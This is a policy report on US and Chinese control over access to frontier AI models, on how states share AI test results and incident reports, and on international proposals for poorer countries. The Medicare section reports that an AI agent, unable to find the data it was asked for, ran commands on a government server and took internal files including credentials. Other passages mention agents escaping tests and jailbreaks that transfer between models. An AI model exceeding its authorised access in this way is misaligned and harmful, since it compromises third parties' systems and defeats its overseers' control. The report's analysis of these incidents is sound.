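In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that both Anthropic's Glasswing list and the partner list for OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval, through a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, and the White House calls participation voluntary.

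Both accounts could be accurate if companies submit their lists voluntarily because they fear the consequences of refusing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the president, makes roughly this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the June order against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

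The administration finished the framework in early August, around the deadline in the executive order, but did not publish it. Axios learned that the text says it does not restrict open models after their release. Companies badly wanted trusted-partner status, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that people outside the administration could not explain how the programme worked. By late September, the White House also wanted American officials to review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

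The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to the document and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so the two pieces are not independent judgements, but the fact that the framework was unpublished does not depend on his politics. An ally whose request fails cannot tell whether a written rule, an official or the company stopped it.

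By November it was little clearer who made these decisions. That month, the new chip rule removed even the unused Biden-era control on exports of closed models' weights. The American government's civilian testing centre might have provided public technical evidence for decisions about access. But it had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

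### China's models as an alternative

A country that Washington turns away can look to China, where most developers release open-weight models. Prices are low, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to American performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Reuters reporting in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Once a ministry has downloaded such a model, the US Commerce Department cannot cut off its access with a letter. These models are a weaker substitute for Mythos 5 in particular, because good general performance does not show that a model can find software flaws as well as Mythos 5 can. Some governments would also hesitate to let a Chinese model examine their networks, even if it ran on their own machines.

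Beijing may close part of this route. Reuters reported in July that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent about a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's top models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) gives the aims as national security and control over cutting-edge technology. Officials discussed limiting access to both open and closed models, making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could invest in Chinese start-ups. Two of Reuters' sources said it was unclear whether or when any of this would take effect, and the talks may have come to nothing.

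The Chinese government could build on existing controls if it decided to restrict overseas access to its models. It already requires licences for exports of listed technologies, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses to the list. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. Business Standard reports that legal scholars have been working on a law that might let Beijing confine frontier systems to the domestic market or withhold them from the public.

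Export limits would hurt China. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) describes them as a reversal of the strategy that made Chinese AI companies global players. Fear of American models seems to be part of the motive. Officials worry that the United States could use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security firm 360, wants China to build an equivalent.

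### Security, commerce or politics?

The security case for restricting these models rests on their ability to find vulnerabilities. Stanciuc reports that Mythos found some in classified American systems within hours during a government test. According to a Reuters account in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), the administration worries most about military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. If such users get the model at the same time as everyone else, they can attack flaws before anyone repairs them. A delay of a few weeks gives defenders a head start, and managed access lets the developer watch for abuse.

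That argument supports restricting access to Mythos 5 better than it supports the order of 12 June, which also covered a public model with strong safeguards. The order barred a Danish hospital's security team as well as Russian intelligence, and as written, it would have left an American criminal free to use Fable 5. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the order hampered defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Officials may have wanted to act fast on an alarming report and narrow the order later, which is roughly what happened. But every institution on the list of 26 June was American, so allied defenders were still waiting for access after American ones had regained it.

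Restricting access can also delay the spread of these capabilities only for a limited time. According to Business Standard, the approach assumes that officials can assess a new model's dangers quickly, that companies will comply, and that nobody will leak or replicate the technology. Companies have complied so far, but the assumption about replication is more doubtful because Chinese developers are already close behind.

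The charge of commercial motive has some support. Officials kept scarce capacity for the government's use, and American companies got a head start with the strongest cyber model. When the Commerce Department eased the order, its spokesman cited both security and America's position as "the global leader in AI". Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could include commercial ones.

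Commercial preference probably shaped who got access first more than it shaped the decision to restrict. A government intent on selling American AI would be unlikely to have switched off a newly launched product around the world. RANE warns that the restrictions could help Chinese rivals sell competing models. On American diplomacy, Brookings notes that a White House official offered in February to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy, but four months later foreigners could not use the best American models at all. Business Standard similarly argues that China's willingness to give up a commercial advantage suggests its security fears may be genuine.

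Political hostility is harder to rule out. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, after the company insisted on limits to the government's use of its models and spoke publicly about its concerns. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California judge ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, and that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in late September by two votes to one. Neither court decided whether the June export order was retaliatory.

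OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, so its treatment suggests a general policy on powerful cyber models. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Its more persuasive complaint is about secrecy, because outsiders would be unable to tell if officials favoured a political friend or a company in which the president's family had invested.

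### What allied governments want

European institutions want to use the models for defence and have openly demanded access to Mythos. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued before July's NATO summit in Ankara that allies can have every capability their adversaries have if they move first. Approval is of limited use for that purpose if it comes months after an American company's.

The United Arab Emirates has asked for more than the Europeans have. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should be "included in the process", so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. The United States could meet the European request by adding names to a list, but to meet Sharaf's it would have to share the decision about who goes on the list, and perhaps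 the classified test behind it.

The June order shut out Australia's security agencies, among others. In Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, says the US government should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She thinks policy may shift after her party's gains in November's elections. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, says his country wants to be first in line but that he understands American caution. He would also like the United States to build AI infrastructure in Australia, where Anthropic is considering training its models. Hosting such a site might give a government more influence over access than friendly relations alone.

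### How far a country can rely on access

There are no published criteria for how a government can qualify for access. The capability threshold is classified, and the commitments that ended the June order concern Anthropic's conduct, so a foreign state cannot earn access by meeting them. Friendly relations do not seem to be enough, as Pax Silica's founding members found in June. Japan's banks may have benefited from a high-level meeting, but other countries can hardly count on the same.

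Users had no useful notice either. Anthropic learned of the June order on the day it had to comply, and its customers learned when the models stopped working. The public heard of the restriction on GPT-5.6 on the day it launched. A company that had built Fable 5 into its software through the API faced a failure in its own product, even if all its staff were American.

Foreign users have almost no way to appeal. The executive order creates no enforceable rights, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under the Act from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, although constitutional claims remain possible. Anthropic got the controls lifted by negotiating and making commitments, but a foreign hospital has no such commitments to offer and would have to ask its own government to intervene. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress accept that the government may need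 to block a dangerous model, but want Congress to set the procedure. The centre also wants judicial review.

Some foreign governments now doubt that they can depend on the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Access to general-purpose models has been fairly dependable apart from one abrupt interruption. Anthropic's older models worked throughout June, and foreign users had Fable 5 back in less than three weeks. For the strongest cyber models, however, a foreign buyer should treat a developer's promise of access as conditional on the consent of the US government, which has not explained how it decides.

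## How do states now share test results and incident reports about AI?

A government that cannot get a frontier model may still want to know what the model can do and whether it has caused harm. The main channels for that information are developers' agreements with the American and British testing institutes, a wider network of institutes, EU law, and an alert line that the United States and China have agreed to set up. Of these, only EU law requires developers to provide information.

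| Channel | Is it binding? | Who receives the data? | May they pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the US CAISI | No | CAISI | No published rule; it has tested some models jointly with Britain |
| Agreements with the UK's AISI | No | AISI | No published general rule; AISI publishes some findings |
| International network of institutes | No | Member institutes | Yes, for joint tests of public models |
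| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office, and sometimes national authorities | To foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement |
| US-China incident channel | A political agreement with no published rules | Not announced | Not announced |

### Agreements with the American and British institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Microsoft and xAI were among those that followed in May 2026, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards.

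Other governments want to see that evidence but have no right to it. The full agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell when CAISI may share a company's results with an ally. Cooperation with Britain was close at first. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. Foreign governments probably learn less from CAISI now that it has stopped publishing its research.

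Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on voluntary arrangements. It publishes some of its findings, but a developer that dislikes them can withhold its next model, so the institute has a reason to respect companies' wishes about what it discloses.

### The American request to test first

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until American officials reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

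The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and had followed this policy for every new frontier model. That would give American defenders a head start, but Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and a delay could deprive both countries of a second opinion on a model before its release.

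It is hard to tell how much testing the request prevented. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If the policy covered every model, American officials may have finished reviewing Astra in time for AISI to test it before release.

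The administration withdrew the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters, so the claim rests on one newspaper's account. Even if the account is right, the episode exposed a weakness in Britain's position, because an informal request from another government was apparently enough to interrupt the supply of models to AISI, the best-funded government body of its kind.

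### Joint tests by the network of institutes

Institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, formed an international network in November 2024. The network is not based on a treaty and has no power to make anyone provide a model. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the scores considerably. Singapore led a second exercise in ten languages, in which safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for fraud, data leaks and cyber risks.

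These exercises help small institutes learn to test properly and make each country's results easier for others to interpret. The institutes could publish freely because they mostly used models that anyone could download, which avoided the harder problem of sharing results on an unreleased model whose developer wants secrecy. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits the work it had been doing.

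### The EU's legal powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model sold in Europe. It can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to source code. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

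The Act gave the Commission these enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026, so the Commission could not yet compel Anthropic when the company refused in May to let EU regulators use Mythos. The Commission also has a weaker legal position when a developer never offers a model in Europe, as with some versions of Mythos.

The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act gives companies two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

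Officials who receive this material must protect trade secrets. The Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A country such as Brazil, which lacks the market size to impose similar duties itself, could therefore negotiate an arrangement to receive information that the EU has the power to require, though the Commission would still decide what to send.

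### The US-China incident channel

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips, so neither side had to trade a chip concession for it. This may help explain why they agreed within a week. On 25 September, after the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese government confirmed both a day later. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence".

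By mid-November, the two governments had still not explained how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that the Americans had not yet published theirs. There is no public evidence that either government has sent an alert.

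Specialists disagree about what should trigger use of the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson also includes deliberate attacks using AI. But a government is unlikely to warn the target of its own attack, so the channel will probably be most useful for accidents and attacks by criminals.

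Triolo adds that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States had no such federal rule in the autumn of 2026. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. But it was still designing a reporting process and considering whether to make it mandatory (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The task force's charter reportedly covers break-ins and attempts to get past safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). A duty to report both would be broad if Congress or an agency enacted it.

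### The Medicare breach as a test of notification

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the company had asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model could not find the answer in published data, it discovered a way to run commands on the server and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

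Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath of the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of old training and evaluation runs. The company began that review after its agents escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

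OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened it about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The institute belongs to the international network, but it seems to have received no earlier warning from the network or OpenAI.

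The email also contained a significant error or omission. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the first account might have left stolen passwords or keys in use. The extra weeks of investigation had not produced a complete report, which is a good reason to send a short warning early and correct it later.

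Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI about the delay. He also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify others, but in this case that organisation did not know about the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer then told a parliamentary hearing that the response had not been good enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026).

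Singapore's national security minister said in October that his country and others had asked the main AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore once it was confident that something had happened, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that it did not commit to a deadline. The promise would not necessarily have helped Australia, since the company decides when it is confident. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis while others want to know at once, and that OpenAI would support legislation that set the rules.

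The EU's five-day deadline might have led to a faster report in a similar case, though lawyers could dispute whether it covers an experimental model that nobody outside the company could use. Under the EU rules, the developer also reports to regulators, who would still have to find and warn the owner of the hacked website. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and could require developers to notify both regulators and the owners of hacked websites.

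### Why the data is hard to share

A detailed test report can help someone misuse the model, and prompts that defeat one company's filter may also work on another's. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that attacks they had developed on open models also worked on commercial ones. Lehane compared incident reporting with the rules for software flaws, under which a researcher usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes after the flaw is fixed. The comparison works well for a flaw in a government website but less well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

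Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A competitor could learn from the logs of a training run what tasks a developer sets its models, how much computing power it uses and where the models fail. OpenAI's review of past activity covered 50 petabytes of data, and sharing the underlying records with a foreign agency would give it a detailed picture of how the company trains its models. Governments have similar worries about sharing test results with rivals, because a warning about an escaped model also reveals something about what that model can do.

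Embarrassment is probably the strongest deterrent to reporting incidents. OpenAI's disclosure led to a parliamentary hearing and a government taskforce, and strengthened the case for new legislation. A company that kept quiet about a similar breach would have faced none of this unless somebody else discovered it. Countries that report disease outbreaks can face a similar penalty. Governments have reputations to protect too, and Australian staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Aviation regulators deal with this partly by removing names from voluntary safety reports and limiting penalties for pilots who submit them. That would be harder with AI, because so few companies could be behind a frontier incident that people might identify the company even with its name removed. A fixed reporting deadline with a serious penalty for missing it would at least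 make it riskier for companies to stay silent than to report.

### Sorting the data by risk

Several proposals would decide who receives a piece of information by how much harm it could do. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, start from a "red line", a capability that nobody wants a model to have, and divide it into earlier, less dangerous abilities. If the red line is attacking a power grid unaided, these abilities might include finding a flaw in industrial software, writing code that exploits it, and moving through a network undetected. As a model acquires more of them, it passes through a series of zones, each with more detailed reporting and tighter protection of the reports.

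Under this scheme, developers would report such abilities to an AI security institute as soon as internal tests found them, well before release. Institutes would share the information with one another, if necessary under states' existing agreements for exchanging classified material. This would give other governments time to prepare, which an incident report cannot do. But countries without such agreements would stop receiving information about a model as it became more dangerous. The scheme also depends on the producer state being willing to share information, and the American request of September suggests that a state may be unwilling to do so for the most dangerous models.

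Biologists have proposed something similar for the data used to train biological AI models. A plan for "Biosecurity Data Levels", published in *Science* in February 2026, would sort data into five tiers, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The tightest controls would apply to data from which a model could learn what makes a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Approved researchers could work with that data in secure computing environments.

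Tiers of this kind would need some adjustment for AI safety data, because the danger it poses can change quickly. A method for getting past a filter is hazardous until the developer fixes the filter and may be fairly harmless afterwards, so each label should have a review date. Cybersecurity teams already use a simple set of labels, the Traffic Light Protocol, to show how widely recipients may share information. Recipients must keep red information to themselves, but they may share amber information within their organisation and with clients who need it, green information within the wider professional community, and clear information with anyone.

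With such labels, OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach in parts. The affected agency needed to know within hours which server was involved, what the agent had taken and how it got in, but nobody in Australia needed the full training logs to fix the vulnerability. Some days later, OpenAI could have sent the national AI institute the task and an account of the missing safeguards, and sent other governments a summary with a warning to check similar websites.

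### Is safety knowledge a public good?

In September 2024 a group of scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere issued a statement in Venice that called AI safety a global public good. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be prevented from using. Knowledge that a safeguard is failing meets the first condition, since Kenya can learn of it without taking anything from Japan, but it meets the second only after it is published. Until then the holder can exclude anyone, as the United States briefly did with pre-release testing in Britain.

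The more serious objection is that some safety research also makes models more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers began partly as a safety technique, then helped turn language models into commercial products. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. This correlation does not prove that a given safety method makes a model more capable, but it does mean that work presented as safety research may mostly be ordinary progress in capability.

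Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) argue that the risk of rivals cooperating on AI safety depends on the subject. In their view, the comparatively suitable areas are shared protocols and ways to verify what another party is doing with AI. Formats for incident reports and statistical standards for tests seem similarly safe to exchange, because they reveal little about how to build a better model.

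Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials could agree fairly easily on how many times to run a test and how to report the margin of error. They will be much more reluctant to share the prompts and retraining methods that bring out a model's hidden abilities, because an intelligence service could use them to get better attacks out of the model.

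## What are countries without frontier developers being offered?

Few governments have a testing agreement with a frontier developer or an alert line to Washington or Beijing. The rest must look to broader proposals, most of them from the second half of 2026. None of the published texts gives any country the right to use a frontier model. The Finnish-Norwegian, Paris and Bridgetown texts are political statements that create no legal duties.

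| Proposal | Supporters | Notable absentees | Access and money | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian Call (September) | 20 states and the European Commission at launch; 32 states by 20 November | At launch: the United States, China, Britain and France | Expertise and trusted evaluation for every region; no money | Tests before release, shared incident reports, perhaps a UN institution |
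| Paris Declaration (November) | Nine governments and nine companies at signing | At signing: the United States and China; Google, Meta and xAI | A public store of test tools and results; no money | Disclosure of known risks; a means of shutting models down |
| Bridgetown Call to Action (November) | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | No known American or Chinese commitment | An appeal for investment; regional pools of chips | A common framework within a year |
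| UN capacity-building fund (proposed) | The UN secretary-general | No named donors | About $3 billion sought | Could pay for local testing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July) | 29 countries at launch | Unclear | Emphasis on technology transfer; no known amounts | Less prominent than in Western schemes |

### The Finnish-Norwegian Call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier AI models on 21 September, after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into real systems. Twenty-two leaders signed the first version, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and South Africa, and of some Pax Silica members, such as Australia and Singapore. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight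 of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. By 20 November, 32 states supported the Call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call sets no thresholds or timetable. Its signatories describe testing as "mandatory", but the two governments with the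 most power over frontier developers had not signed.

"Access" in this text mostly means evaluators' access to models and poorer countries' access to expertise. The leaders hope to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in the benefits of AI, but none of them promises to narrow it. A health ministry in Nairobi might learn from such a scheme whether a model was safe, but it would still have to buy the model on whatever terms the developer and the developer's government allowed.

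### The Paris Declaration

Governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' copy lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but no Chinese developer. President Emmanuel Macron of France later counted 18 government leaders and 11 AI company leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

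For a country with little testing capacity, the most useful promise is the signatories' agreement to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository could hold testing tools, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A university in Sierra Leone could then repeat an existing test instead of designing its own. But the findings a government most needs when preparing for an attack, such as how well a model writes working exploits, are likely to count as sensitive.

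Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have a way to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That would cover an agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare website, which OpenAI was running on its own systems, but not a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. The wording on outside evaluation is weaker, because developers have to support it only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now allows only American and British testers could probably continue to do so.

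The signatories were also cautious about incidents, recognising the value of sharing timely information but agreeing only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A government in Australia's position would still have no deadline to hold a company to. The developers' promise to comply with safety standards covers those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the promise is of little use to a country without such an authority.

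### The Bridgetown appeal and the UN fund

Two weeks after Paris, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot manage these things alone.

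Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. He described common terminology and comparable evaluations that countries could build into their own systems, in an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. This could save a small government a good deal of work, since it could adopt a tested method instead of inventing one. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep governments interested. Gill said there would be chances to make progress at a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, a Swiss summit in June and the G20 meeting in Manchester in December.

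According to Berliner Zeitung, the summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is the hosts' political appeal and has no firm funding, and it is unclear who will formally support it. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that both governments joined 84 others in a New Delhi declaration in February, which critics called too generic to protect the public. The two governments may also sign the Bridgetown text if it requires equally little of them.

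Guterres would like a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to pay for some of this. He called for $3 billion in a speech earlier in 2026 (summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*), but by November the UN still had no named donors. It does have a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM (2026), so a donor could build on what exists.

Three billion dollars is less than 1% of what American technology companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, so the fund could not make its recipients frontier developers. It could still help researchers a great deal. A third of the money could buy 25,000 chips, assuming a price of $40,000 each with servers included. Gill says that researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes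 AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*).

### China's organisation

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Mills reports that most of its 29 signatories are low- and middle-income countries and that it emphasises technology transfer and development over safety and rights. His article names no members apart from China and gives no amounts of money or computing power. The signatories appear to have accepted a founding agreement, but it is not clear whether that agreement obliges China to deliver anything.

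An emphasis on technology transfer comes closer to what many of these governments want than the Paris text does. China can also offer something real, since its developers already give away strong models. But if Beijing imposes the limits on foreign access that its officials were discussing that month, members might get older models or exemptions that non-members lack. Exemptions would make membership much more valuable and give China more influence over the members.

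### What developing countries ask for

Countries without frontier developers most consistently ask for a part in writing the rules. At a Security Council session in September, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or merely receive standards they had not shaped. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) also quotes the prime minister of Belize, who fears dependence on foreign technology and rules. Outlook India reports that India's foreign minister wants developing countries to share tools they have built themselves. They could do this without permission from a producer state, though India has more such tools to share than most of them.

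The UN has met part of this demand. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Attending lets them state their views, but it has little effect on which countries the United States lists as trusted partners. President Trump told the General Assembly that warnings about AI were greatly exaggerated, so he is unlikely to let a UN body created to manage those risks make decisions about American models.

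Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies together set up regional pools of GPUs. Sharing makes sense because a university may need many chips for a month and none for the rest of the year. Deciding where to put them is difficult because the host country would control the electricity, the building and, in a dispute, the machines. In much of Southeast Asia, a pool might also need an American licence under the November chip rule.

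Tests in local languages would cost far less. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung. Users can also get round safeguards more easily in some languages with little text online. Native speakers can write questions and judge the answers through an ordinary paid account, so a country can do much of this testing without a special agreement with the developer.

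In an interview, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said yes when asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said the ability to stop using a product "has to be a condition of the sale".

A customer who uses a model through the developer's servers can already stop sending it requests. Barbados would gain more from a contractual right to make the vendor halt an agent already working inside a ministry's systems. Conditions of sale would not help against an agent that someone launches from another country, so the duty to pay matters more for the hacked bank. In Paris, policy makers recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible when harm crosses borders, but set no rule. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer might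 rather lose the sale than rewrite its contract, but it would find it harder to refuse several Caribbean governments buying together.

### Can countries do without frontier models?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, argued just before the Bridgetown summit that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity. It said a country should start from the problem it wants to solve and the resources it has, and can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build narrow models for particular tasks. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel considers the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models uncertain. By contrast, the panel finds that specialised applications in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*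 from UNIN, the UN's innovation network.

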